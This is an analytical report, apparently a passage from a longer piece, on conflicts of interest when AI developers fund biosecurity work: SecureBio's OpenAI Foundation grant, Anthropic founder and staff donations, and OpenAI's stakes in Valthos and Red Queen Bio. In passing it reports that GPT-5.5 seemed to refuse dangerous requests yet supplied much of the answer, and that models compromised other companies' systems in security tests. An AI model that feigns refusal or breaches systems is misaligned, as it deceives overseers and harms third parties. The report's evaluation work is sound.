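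The Foundation cites these commitments in its defence. It describes itself as a separate nonprofit that operates independently of the company, and says the attorneys general helped strengthen its governance. When it appointed Christiano, it called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and argued that people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions make its governance stronger. He also joined the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, including the company. Because he has no vote on the company's board, he is less exposed than most of his colleagues to the conflict between the two roles.

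These are reasonable answers to Weissman, who doubts that the charity controls the company. A grantee worries about the opposite, that the company might influence the charity. The conditions were written to preserve the Foundation's power over OpenAI, and they don't protect a nonprofit that publishes a damaging report on an OpenAI model while its grant is up for renewal. Most of the directors who oversee that grant also sit on OpenAI's board. The nonprofit would have to rely on the terms of its own grant and on the directors' willingness to keep their two roles separate.

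## SecureBio's $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation

In August 2026, SecureBio announced that its outbreak-detection division had accepted $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation. SecureBio's other division tests OpenAI's models before release, and OpenAI sometimes pays for the tests. On the day of the announcement, Jeff Kaufman, who heads the detection division, published *Thoughts on Taking OpenAI Foundation Funding*, which explains why he took the money and what worried him about it. The essay is unusually frank for a grantee and contains most of the arguments a critic would make.

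### What the money buys

The detection division runs metagenomic sequencing on wastewater and nasal swabs. It now takes about fourteen days to turn a collected sample into a result that someone can act on, and SecureBio plans to cut that to three days within a year. If infections doubled every three days, an outbreak would grow about 25-fold during a fourteen-day wait but only double during a three-day one.

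Better logistics should account for most of the time saved. SecureBio intends to transport samples faster, automate the steps that prepare them for sequencing, and reorganise its data processing to use short bursts of extra computing power.

SecureBio also wants to reach an average of 80 billion read pairs a week. A sequencing machine reads a fragment of DNA from both ends, and the two readings make a pair. A new virus might account for very few of the pairs in a sewage sample, so reading more pairs gives a better chance of noticing it early. The laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week, but it has been running well below that because flow cells, the chips on which the sequencing happens, and other supplies are expensive. Part of the grant therefore pays for supplies that SecureBio will have to buy again the following year.

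SecureBio will expand the swab programme to three more cities, check whether its methods systematically miss any class of virus, and pay outside consultants to look for ways an attacker could evade the system. SecureBio hopes to prove that detection can be fast enough to be useful, and to give governments and foundations a better idea of what a full system would cost. It doesn't claim that this work would protect a country, which would take far more money.

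The grant is about five times as large as the February 2025 grant to the same programme, which Good Ventures recorded in *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory*.

### How the grant came about

The first contact was with the company, in May 2025, when Kaufman met Yo Shavit, who worked on national security policy at OpenAI and was thinking about how to prepare for models that could seriously help someone cause a pandemic. They had a call, and Kaufman shared his notes with colleagues, whose main response was that OpenAI could start by not making such models.

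Kaufman thought this was fair in many ways. But other developers were moving quickly too, so he expected the danger to grow even if OpenAI stopped. Over the next few months he and Shavit discussed how to speed up SecureBio's work, and Shavit introduced him to Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. Shavit and Zaremba then left OpenAI for the Foundation, where the talks continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, dates Zaremba's move to March. By April the talks had been going well for months, but SecureBio still had no answer.

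About fifteen months passed between the first call and the announcement, and Kaufman mentions a lot of due diligence in that time. The grant grew out of a personal introduction. A nonprofit that had never met anyone at OpenAI would have had a harder time getting a hearing, and one that had made enemies there might not have gotten one. Kaufman's impression is that the Foundation makes its own decisions, but he dealt with the same people there as he had at the company.

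### The protections

SecureBio and Kaufman describe these safeguards against the conflict:

- The grant may fund only the detection division. SecureBio keeps the money in a separate account and charges the division's expenses to it.
- The grant places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may research, publish or say.
- The two divisions have separate leadership, budgets and deliverables. Nobody in detection reviews the AI team's assessments before they come out.
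- Kaufman has promised to speak up publicly if anyone uses the detection money to put pressure on the AI team, and to resign if necessary.

SecureBio wanted the restriction on spending, and the Foundation made it a condition. Shavit also asked to review SecureBio's policies to check that they protected the AI team well enough. That was sensible, though it is a little odd for a funder to judge whether a grantee is protected enough from the funder itself.

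*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, from Apollo Research, another evaluator, sets a different rule. It prohibits miscellaneous grants from organisations whose models Apollo evaluates, but allows payment for the evaluations themselves. Whether that rule would have blocked this grant depends on whether OpenAI and its Foundation count as one organisation. They are legally separate, but Kaufman describes their boards as almost identical.

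### Where the two divisions still meet

Both divisions answer to the same executive director, Ben Mueller. He is also close to the testing work. *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe's farewell as head of the AI team, describes Mueller as a partner in the team's technical and strategic decisions. Mueller is responsible for the whole organisation, so he can't ignore the detection division's finances as Jasper Götting, Donoughe's successor, can. If worry about the grant ever reached the AI team, it would more likely come through Mueller than through Kaufman, who might never hear of it. Nothing in the public record suggests that this has happened.

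The divisions also work together. In 2025 the AI team helped build a tool that sorts the sequences the detection system flags as suspicious and passes the most important to human experts. Mueller and Donoughe wrote that they were excited to do more such projects. If they do, SecureBio will have to decide whether the detection budget should cover an AI researcher's month of work on the detection system. The sums would probably be small, but the divisions' finances would be less separate than their budgets make them appear.

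The Foundation's grant can also support other work indirectly. The $4 million in general support that SecureBio received in November 2024 was meant to last three years, according to Open Philanthropy. If some of that money would otherwise have gone to detection, the Foundation's grant frees that money for other uses, including model testing. Most restricted grants have this effect, and accounting can't entirely prevent it.

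Kaufman repeatedly consulted the AI team while the grant was pending, and by his account its members encouraged him to accept because they didn't expect it to affect their work. Not telling them would have removed the temptation for a few months, but it would have denied them a say in a decision that put their reputation at risk.

SecureBio's written rules for assessments require it to disclose funding and any other relevant conflict of interest. A pending $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a quarter of OpenAI, would seem to require disclosure in assessments of OpenAI's models. SecureBio published its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol tests before it announced the grant, and the summary doesn't mention the grant. The rules came out after the summary, so SecureBio may have since closed this gap in its disclosures.

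### Would SecureBio soften its criticism?

Kaufman's first worry is that the AI team might go easy on OpenAI to improve the detection division's chances of getting more money. He considers the GPT-5.5 assessment the strongest evidence against this. In April, while the grant was undecided, the AI team reported that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous request but then gave much of the answer. Kaufman calls this the biggest concern the team documented and says the safeguards were "illusory" on the relevant benchmarks.

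The episode does rule out the crudest kind of influence, because the AI team published an uncomfortable finding at about the worst possible time. Kaufman didn't choose the timing, since the test date depended on OpenAI's release schedule.

It is much weaker evidence about slow drift. If the prospect of money led the team to soften one assessment in five, any single assessment would still have an 80% chance of being unaffected. The pressure in April may also have been weaker than it looks, because the Foundation had said it wanted the AI team to be independent, and a suspiciously gentle report could have hurt the application.

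The report is also milder than Kaufman's description of it. Its opening summary describes "relatively robust refusals", and the finding that Kaufman considers the biggest appears only in the detailed sections. SecureBio's AI team may have judged that finding's importance better than Kaufman did, since he isn't close to their work and two of the three protein-design steps that leaked answers were routine. But a report softened by the grant might have looked much the same, with every finding in print and the most damaging one several pages in, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

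In its next assessment, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer high-risk prompts than the best models did, which is hard to read as a favour to OpenAI. But in the same post it said it expected its analysis to help OpenAI "continue to deploy AI models that lessen the risk of biological misuse". This is probably just courtesy towards a company that had given it access, but it assumes that OpenAI's models reduce the risk, which none of SecureBio's tests had shown.

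Any drift will probably appear in sentences like that one before it appears in the scores. The AI team has little room to be generous when it scores a model on a fixed set of questions, but it has a lot of discretion over what to test next, what to put in the summary and which adjective to use. Comparing how SecureBio describes OpenAI's models with how it describes other developers' models that scored about the same, before and after August 2026, would provide better evidence than any one report. Kaufman asks readers to point out anything unfairly positive or unfairly harsh, since evaluators might also overcorrect.

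He also argues that the grant adds little to existing pressures. OpenAI covered the cost of the GPT-5.5 assessment, and no division separates that payment from the people who do the testing. He is right that this tie is closer, but a week of testing can hardly cost more than a small fraction of $17.2 million. He told a reader that his biggest worry "by far" is that developers choose who gets access and on what terms. An evaluator that loses access has nothing to publish before a release, even if others fund it well. He would like governments to require developers to submit to evaluation.

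### Would developers relax their own safeguards?

Kaufman's second worry is that developers who believe the world is better defended will put less effort into making their models safe. He thinks the effect is real but small. The grant would let SecureBio notice an attack earlier, but it would not prevent the attack or undo most of the damage. He says that reputation, the law and conscience push developers towards safeguards much more strongly than one grant pushes them away.

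One reader objected that these forces were plainly failing at OpenAI, and Kaufman largely agreed. He replied that commercial pressure and the race between developers were stronger, so he couldn't see how the grant, a "rounding error" beside the incentive to go faster, would make OpenAI any more reckless. His essay had argued instead that strong pressures keep the safeguards in place whatever SecureBio does. Both arguments conclude that the grant changes little, but the reply is much less reassuring about OpenAI's safety in general.

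Kaufman also argues that if making the world safer were bad because developers would then relax, people should visibly increase the danger to frighten developers into action, which is a terrible idea. This reductio works against someone who thinks the relaxation would outweigh the benefit, but not against someone who thinks it would cancel, say, a third of the benefit.

The best evidence that anyone near OpenAI thinks in these terms comes from Zaremba, who runs the Foundation's resilience programme. He told Heath that "there is no way to align fire" and that people need to be "resilient to the outcomes". Heath took this to mean that Zaremba and OpenAI were comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable. A developer could use that idea to excuse weaker safeguards. But Zaremba also writes that aligning the models remains critical, and he has made model safety one of his programme's four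 subjects, though he doesn't decide which safeguards OpenAI uses.

There is also no obvious formal way for better detection to change those decisions. OpenAI classifies a model by how much dangerous help it might be able to give, which does not depend on how fast a wastewater laboratory works. Executives could still let better detection influence how much risk they accept, but that would be a mistake, because SecureBio itself describes the grant as paying for a demonstration.

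### Political cover

Kaufman's biggest concern is that OpenAI could point to the grant as proof that it is dealing with biological risk, and so avoid pressure to do something more costly and more useful.

OpenAI was already presenting outside defences as part of its answer to biological risk. Its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, lists support for threat detection alongside safeguards and evaluations. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the company's own safety measures, then offers free use of its biology model for work that includes early detection. A lobbyist could add SecureBio to these examples with little exaggeration, even though the Foundation, rather than the company, made the grant.

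Kaufman thinks the grant is a poor way to buy goodwill because many people dismiss engineered pandemics as science fiction, and that free museum tickets for local children would get OpenAI better publicity. That is probably true of the general public, but legislators and officials are the ones who could impose costly rules on OpenAI, and museum tickets wouldn't address any questions they have about bioweapons. The press doesn't seem to find the subject too strange. When OpenAI gave money to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Scientific American ran the headline "OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons".

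The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory, worth about $134 million, that will use AI to detect biological threats. According to Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide model credits worth up to twice that amount. Matt Clifford of Anthropic said that the work would contribute to "the safe deployment of AI". His remark shows how naturally a developer can connect public biodefence with the safety of its own product, though he may well be right and the laboratory may be an excellent idea.

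Kaufman offers no protection here beyond asking other people to keep pressing OpenAI and not to accept the grant as an excuse. SecureBio set a good example in its announcement by thanking the Foundation while pointing out that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently compromised other companies' systems during security tests.

### What refusing would have cost

Most of the published criticism came from readers' comments on Kaufman's essay. One reader argued that admitting a conflict does nothing to fix it, and that a multi-year grant would have been a real gesture of independence. Kaufman answered that SecureBio had asked for only one year of funding, and that this might have been his mistake. It probably was a mistake, because SecureBio will likely assess several more OpenAI models before the money runs out, without knowing whether the grant will be renewed. Its pre-release tests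 of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took place within three months of each other.

The same reader raised a broader objection: people at AI companies also tell themselves that their contribution makes little difference and that someone else would do the work if they refused. Kaufman asked where that reasoning goes wrong. One answer is that the reasoning can be sound for each grant but misleading about all of them together. If every nonprofit in the field decides that its own grant makes little difference, developers and their shareholders could end up paying for most of the field.

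Kaufman estimated that refusing only OpenAI-linked money would have delayed SecureBio's detection work by about six months. He thought refusing money linked to any AI developer would have made fundraising extremely hard, and would probably have forced the detection division to shrink drastically or move to work it considered less valuable. He was thinking mainly of money from employees of Anthropic, which SecureBio also evaluates, though he would probably include money from Coefficient Giving.

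## Donations by Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and about half of its 5,300 staff take part in a scheme for donating some of theirs. The donations could be enormous, but hardly any of the money has a publicly known recipient. Kaufman has the same worry about these donations as about the OpenAI Foundation's grant, because SecureBio also tests Anthropic's models.

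### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January 2026 essay that all the founders would donate "80% of our wealth", according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October refers more narrowly to 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic", according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The difference is probably small, but cash from shares a founder has already sold is wealth and may not count as equity. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, both sold shares in April 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*.

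*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the prospectus also calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. A founder who gave half as much or waited thirty years would break a public promise but would not breach a contract.

Estimates of what the pledge is worth have risen more than fivefold in ten months, entirely because Anthropic's valuation rose.

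| Date | Basis of the estimate | Value of 80% of the founders' shares |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Forbes's estimate of $3.7 billion per founder | $21 billion |
| October 2026 | Price in the last private funding round | $79 billion |
| 18 November 2026 | Price at the public share sale, $83 | $112 billion |
| 23 November 2026 | Closing price, $87.64 | $119 billion |

The January row uses a figure that Fortune (2026) reported at the time, before Forbes had accounted for talks that would nearly double the company's valuation. The founders have almost equal stakes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each, so each has pledged about $16 billion at the IPO price. About a thousandth of that would match the OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio.

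### How Anthropic matches staff donations

Anthropic matches employees' donations of shares to charity with shares of its own. It adds three shares for each one donated by staff whose offer letters came before 17 May 2024, and one for each share donated by staff whose letters came on or after that date. If someone hired in 2022 donates 1,000 shares, charity can receive 4,000, worth about $350,000 at the 23 November price. The same donation from someone hired in 2025 produces 2,000 shares.

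Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. TechCrunch assumed a price of about $95 a share. At the 23 November price, the total would be about $70 billion instead of $76 billion.

If the estimate is right, Anthropic itself will supply about 70% of what looks like staff giving. In *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes the matching scheme as a cost to the company's investors, which it is, because each matching share slightly reduces existing shareholders' stake.

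Donations are harder to estimate than pledges, but Anthropic's accounts include one round of them. Staff donated shares in August 2026, and Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match them. It settled this in October with about 28 million shares, according to Protos. Staff would have given about 9 million shares of their own if every donor had qualified for the three-for-one match, or 28 million if every donor had been matched one-for-one. At the board's valuation of about $71 a share, charities therefore received stock worth between $2.7 billion and $4 billion, including the match. The matching part was about 5% of the total that TechCrunch expects.

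News reports often add these gifts to a third pool, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which accounts for about half of TechCrunch's widely quoted total of $156 billion. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so a grant from it would be a company grant rather than a gift from founders or staff. The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* reports that the fund may support nonprofits or directly pay communities that automation has hurt.

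### From shares to a nonprofit's bank account

Before the listing, staff could sell shares only when Anthropic arranged a sale. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes one in 2025, when people with at least two years at the company could sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million each. The next sale, in April 2026, was at $25.91 a share. Anyone who sold then and donated the cash gave less than a third of what the same shares would have sold for in November, so donors had a good financial reason to wait or to donate the shares themselves.

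A typical donation now goes through five steps.

1. The employee's shares vest, which means that the employee owns them outright, and the employee donates some of them. Anthropic adds the match in non-voting stock.
2. The shares go into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that exists to run such accounts. The charity owns the assets from then on. The donor gets any tax deduction at once, can't take the gift back, and may recommend grants at any later date.
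3. The charity sells the shares for cash when the rules on selling allow it.
4. The donor chooses a cause, often with a paid adviser, or leaves the choice to a regranting body, which collects money from several donors and picks the recipients itself.
5. The money goes to the nonprofit, directly or through the regranting body.

The third step is holding up much of the money. Most shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the prospectus of 18 November, or until about 17 May 2027, although the ban could end earlier once Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Many employees cannot give away most of their shares before spring either. The founders must wait up to a year, although some of their shares could be released about halfway through.

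The fourth step has no deadline. A donor-advised fund does not have to pay out anything in a given year, whereas an American private foundation must generally distribute about 5% of its assets. Adam Nash told the Associated Press that people in AI "are giving now", but he has an obvious interest in saying so because he runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors did, but notes that few technology executives have given away most of their money. Both men's comments appear in the Associated Press report, which KSL published as *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

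### Where the public loses sight of the donor

Donations become hard to trace once the shares are in a donor-advised fund. Anthropic's accounts show the total it spends on matching. The charity that runs the fund publishes the names of the nonprofits it pays and the amounts, but it does not have to say who recommended each grant. A nonprofit that receives $500,000 this way can truthfully report it as a grant from the charity. The tax authority may learn the names of the nonprofit's large donors, but the public copy of the nonprofit's filing can leave them out.

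A regranting body can hide the source of the money a second time, because the grant carries the regranting body's name. A founder who set up a private foundation would leave a much clearer record, since private foundations have to publish their grants and the names of their large contributors. The founders could still do this. Sataua lists private foundations as an option, along with donor-advised funds and direct gifts to charities.

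Anonymity can make a nonprofit more independent. If SecureBio received $500,000 from a donor-advised fund and did not know that the donor worked at Anthropic, the gift could not affect how it wrote about Claude. But large gifts usually follow conversations between the donor and the nonprofit. Donor-advised funds make it easy, without anyone doing anything improper, to end up with the worst arrangement, in which the nonprofit knows who is paying and its readers do not.

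### What has reached biological risk work

No public total exists for gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff to biological risk work, and no nonprofit in the field appears to have named one of them as a donor and disclosed the amount. Kaufman comes closest by mentioning Anthropic employees, but he gives no sum and does not make clear whether any money has arrived.

Other causes are more visible than biological risk. The Associated Press reports interest in global poverty and animal welfare. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, said he had been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and that his relationships with donors' advisers might matter more. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said at least one founder would soon give to a savings programme for children. People who build AI models may not favour defences against AI-assisted pandemics in their giving,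 even if many worry about such pandemics at work.

A small share of the roughly $70 billion in staff pledges and matches would greatly increase funding for biological risk work. One percent would be $700 million, about seven times what Coefficient Giving expects to direct to biosecurity in 2026. There is no evidence yet that even 0.1% will go to this work.

Some Anthropic wealth may also reach the field through donors who never worked there. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. According to the Associated Press, they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but they have not said which nonprofit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that the organisation "might grow a lot". If it handles much of the new giving, a nonprofit that turns from Anthropic's staff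 to Coefficient Giving, its oldest large donor, may still depend on Anthropic's share price.

### The case that these donors are independent

An Anthropic engineer who donates to SecureBio does so as an individual, not on Anthropic's behalf. The engineer probably has no say in which outside organisation tests the next model, and cannot end a testing contract if the results are embarrassing. Anthropic can't reclaim shares that already belong to a donor-advised fund. If a harsh report offends one employee, a nonprofit can approach others, but it would have no such option if a single foundation's board controlled all the money.

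Many of the donors may also have wanted to give money away long before they were wealthy. According to the Associated Press, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they discussed which charities could do the most good.

Once a donor-advised fund has sold its Anthropic stock and bought other assets, a fall in Anthropic's value also no longer shrinks the account. The OpenAI Foundation would need to sell a vast amount of stock to get the same protection.

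### The case that they are not

About 2,600 people take part in the staff scheme, but most of the money belongs to the seven founders. At the public sale price, their pledge is worth about $112 billion, compared with about $20 billion for the shares staff have pledged from their own holdings. Even with Anthropic's match included, the founders would control more than 60% of the total.

It also fits the founders badly because they run the company. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Daniela Amodei and her co-founders believe philanthropy is part of how Anthropic should operate. Giving away their shares would not much reduce their control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A founder who keeps 2% of their shares from the time of the listing still helps decide how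 to cast those votes. SecureBio could therefore receive a personal gift from someone who also has authority over its access to Claude. The OpenAI Foundation at least has to make its grants through a legally separate organisation.

Ordinary staff have weaker ties, but their giving is linked to the company's governance. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees get votes on certain special matters almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust that appoints most of Anthropic's board. Because pledging more shares gives someone more say over the company, it is harder to describe the pledge as a purely private decision.

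A fall in Anthropic's share price would also make all these donors poorer at once. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a drop of 21%. A serious outbreak that investigators traced to help from Claude would hurt the donors' reputations too. Even without instructions, an employee could dislike a report that makes such an outbreak look likely.

A modest gift from an employee with no role in safety testing probably puts less pressure on SecureBio than the OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million does. A large gift from a founder could create more pressure, especially if SecureBio hoped for another.

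SecureBio could also apply the separation between its divisions to donations from Anthropic's founders and staff. But readers would find it harder to check whether it worked, because the OpenAI Foundation's grant has a public size and date, unlike gifts from Anthropic's staff. To spot the bias that Kaufman asked them to look for, readers would need to know roughly how much Anthropic's people give and when. SecureBio could tell them without naming donors by publishing the total it knowingly receives each year from the founders and employees of each company whose models it tests.

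## OpenAI's investments in Valthos and Red Queen Bio

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI also funded biological defence by buying shares in two start-ups: Valthos, which writes software for analysing biological threats, and Red Queen Bio, which designs antibody drugs. Unlike donations, these investments could make OpenAI a profit. Red Queen Bio also works with AI developers to identify the biological dangers their models create, so OpenAI owns part of a company that studies OpenAI's products.

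### Who invested, and how much

Both companies raised the money in seed rounds, which are early sales of shares in a start-up.

| | Valthos | Red Queen Bio |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 24 October 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
| Size of the round | $30 million | $15 million |
| Investors | OpenAI Startup Fund, Lux Capital, Founders Fund | OpenAI (lead investor), Cerberus Ventures, Fifty Years, Halcyon Futures |
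| Amount from OpenAI | Not public | Not public |
| Product | Software that analyses threats and helps update medicines | Antibodies against viruses |
| Likely main customers | Governments and life-science companies | Governments, for most of the planned drugs |

Valthos's $30 million came from OpenAI, Founders Fund and Lux Capital together, as Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI backs a new venture trying to thwart AI bio attacks*, a copy of a Bloomberg story, reports. Some headlines wrongly attribute the full amount to OpenAI, including LeoDex's *OpenAI launches biodefense program with $30M Valthos investment* and *OpenAI backs biosecurity startup Valthos with $30 million funding* (2025), although the latter article names all three investors. If the three invested equally, OpenAI's share was $10 million.

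The OpenAI Startup Fund invested in Valthos, according to the start-up's announcement, which PYMNTS summarises in *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*. Venture funds often invest money from outside partners, so some of the fund's investment may not have been OpenAI's money.

It is less clear which part of OpenAI invested in Red Queen Bio. Seetharaman's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* names only "OpenAI", as does Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised the start-up. TechInformed's *OpenAI leads 15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity* mentions the Startup Fund only as an earlier investor in Valthos. OpenAI's chief compliance officer and some of its directors approved the deal, which suggests that the company invested directly, though a subsidiary could hold the shares. Nothing suggests that the OpenAI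 Foundation took part in either deal.

Red Queen Bio had raised a total of $36 million by September 2026, according to *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. It is unclear who supplied the $21 million raised after the seed round, or whether OpenAI bought more shares.

### What the companies sell

Valthos had nine staff when it announced its funding. Its software combines biological data from commercial and government sources, such as air and wastewater monitoring. The company also builds AI systems to work out what a genetic sequence does and how to adapt existing medicines to it. MedPath's *Valthos secures 30 million to develop AI powered biodefense platform* reports the company's claim that this could cut the time between identifying a threat and developing a response from months to hours. The claim can only apply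 to analysis and design, because someone still has to make, test and deliver the drug. Valthos plans to rely on pharmaceutical firms for manufacturing and distribution.

Valthos's chief executive, Kathleen McMahon, used to run the life sciences division of Palantir, a software company with large government contracts. Built In's *Valthos Secures $30M Seed Funding for AI Biodefense Systems* (2025) describes Valthos as working with government and life-science organisations.

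Red Queen Bio uses AI to design antibodies, proteins that attach to a virus and can stop it from infecting cells. It produces the candidates in cultured cells, tests them in the laboratory and feeds the results back into its models. The company wants antibodies that bind very tightly, because patients would then need less of them. If the dose fell to a tenth, the same factory could protect ten times as many people. Constantin reports that the company is starting with bird flu and other influenza viruses and plans its first clinical trials in 2027. It wants to target coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox later.

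Influenza is a sensible first target for a start-up because it returns every year and vaccines give some patients little protection. Ordinary investors will fund products that protect those patients. RQ Bio (2026), a British company unrelated to Red Queen Bio despite the similar name, raised $115 million from biotechnology investors for an antibody meant to protect high-risk patients for a whole flu season.

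Few private customers would buy a drug against an Ebola-like virus that nobody has caught yet. In *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, Coller calls for a permanent US government programme for rapid countermeasures, and accepts that it might go unused for decades. A venture fund usually wants its money back much sooner, so it would need a government to pay the company it backs just for being ready.

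Hannu Rajaniemi, a co-founder of Red Queen Bio, wrote when he launched the company that governments could not keep expanding their biodefence budgets as fast as AI advances. He said the company was borrowing ideas from catastrophe insurance and working with AI developers on a business model. If the developers end up paying for the company's biodefence work, OpenAI could be Red Queen Bio's part-owner, research partner and customer.

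### What shares give OpenAI that a grant would not

An investor with 10% of Red Queen Bio would get about $100 million if a drug company bought it for $1 billion. Early investors often also negotiate rights to regular financial reports and first refusal on new shares, and sometimes a seat on the board. The terms of these two deals are private, so OpenAI may have all of these rights or none.

A lead investor has some power over a start-up even without a board seat. If it declines to invest in the next round, other investors may wonder what it knows, and the start-up may have to sell shares at a lower price. A nonprofit that loses a grant can at least tell its other donors that the funder's priorities changed.

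The value of the shares also depends partly on how much people fear biological threats. US spending on civilian biodefence rose from roughly $700 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002, after the anthrax letters. A company that already has a working product and good government contacts could grow very quickly after a similar shock.

An obvious criticism is that OpenAI can sell the technology that makes an attack easier and then profit from the cure. This is weak as a claim about deliberate profiteering. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it made these investments, so a $100 million gain would have been 0.02% of its value. An attack traced to one of its models would almost certainly cost it far more.

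The more plausible worry is that OpenAI will prefer investments, which might pay for themselves, to refusals and delayed releases, which cost it money. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Seetharaman that "more technology" was one of the best ways to reduce the risk, and that OpenAI would consider backing other start-ups working on similar problems. The investments are part of a wider OpenAI programme of biodefence grants, free model access and policy proposals.

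Kwon's argument is reasonable up to a point. The AI that helps someone design a virus may also help a defender design an antibody. Red Queen Bio calls its version of this idea "defensive co-scaling", meaning that defences should use the leading AI models so that they improve as the models do. But AI speeds up only some of the work. Red Queen Bio started in 2025 and does not expect to begin trials before 2027, even against a family of viruses that scientists have studied for decades. Olivia Scharfman, a biotechnology fellow at the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, told the Wall Street Journal that attackers can take as long as they like while defenders "don’t have years to design a countermeasure". Faster design helps, but a countermeasure still needs trials and factories, whereas a safeguard that stops the attacker from getting help does not.

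### OpenAI's history with Red Queen Bio

Rajaniemi and Nikolai Eroshenko had been building another company, Helix Nano, since 2016. It develops treatments based on mRNA, the molecule used in some COVID-19 vaccines. According to Kwon, Helix Nano had worked with OpenAI on tests of the biological risks of AI. Rajaniemi says the two companies saw models come up with new laboratory methods in their joint work, which made him hopeful about drug design and worried about virus design. He and Eroshenko spun out Red Queen Bio to work on defences.

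Three of OpenAI's leaders had a personal financial interest in the deal. Altman and the board member Nicole Seligman had invested in Helix Nano and received shares in Red Queen Bio as part of the transaction. Kwon had an indirect stake, which OpenAI valued at less than $2,500, through the start-up incubator Y Combinator. An OpenAI spokesperson told Seetharaman that none of the three took part in approving the investment, and that directors without a conflict reviewed it.

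That was the right way to make the decision, but the conflict continues as long as they hold the shares. OpenAI may later have to decide whether to give Red Queen Bio early access to a model, buy its services or invest again. The Foundation, whose board is almost identical to the company's, lists drugs among the defences it might fund. If it considered paying for antibodies, any director with Red Queen Bio shares would have to step aside again.

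About a month after announcing the investment, OpenAI published *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, which describes an experiment it ran with Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 tried to improve a standard method for cloning DNA, in which scientists insert a piece of DNA into cells that then copy it. As Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) explains, the model suggested changes, human scientists carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to suggest more. After several rounds, the method was 79 times as efficient. That multiple depends heavily on how good the method was to begin with, and the scientists still did all the lab work by hand. Even so, the experiment tested whether a model's ideas work when somebody tries them, which SecureBio's question sets cannot test.

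The result was good publicity for OpenAI as well as evidence about risk, since it suggested that GPT-5 could do useful science. The finding would be more convincing if a laboratory with no ties to OpenAI repeated it.

### When the owner's model is the hazard

In a statement published by its partner AbTherx (2026), Red Queen Bio describes its job as "mapping AI-enabled biothreats" and building medical countermeasures. Its business and its funding could distort its account of the danger in opposite directions. The company sells protection, so it benefits if governments believe that AI makes attacks more likely. But OpenAI, its lead investor, would not welcome a public report that GPT-6 Astra, for example, was unusually dangerous. These pressures don't cancel out, because a company could satisfy both by warning loudly about AI in general and saying very little about OpenAI's models.

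There is no evidence that Red Queen Bio has done this. It does not appear to have published a model assessment comparable to SecureBio's, so there is little to check. The company may have good reason to keep some findings private, because a detailed map of threats would also help an attacker. But outsiders then have to rely on the judgement of a company that OpenAI partly owns.

Anthropic or Google could hesitate to give Red Queen Bio early access to a new Claude or Gemini model because OpenAI holds shares in the company. Red Queen Bio might need that access to find the model's dangers. A confidentiality agreement could cover the model itself, but it would be harder to ensure that OpenAI learned nothing about a rival's progress through ordinary conversations with Red Queen Bio.

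Red Queen Bio is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit. Rajaniemi says its governance puts the mission ahead of any single partnership. But the public has little power to enforce that mission, because generally only shareholders can sue over it, and OpenAI is a shareholder.

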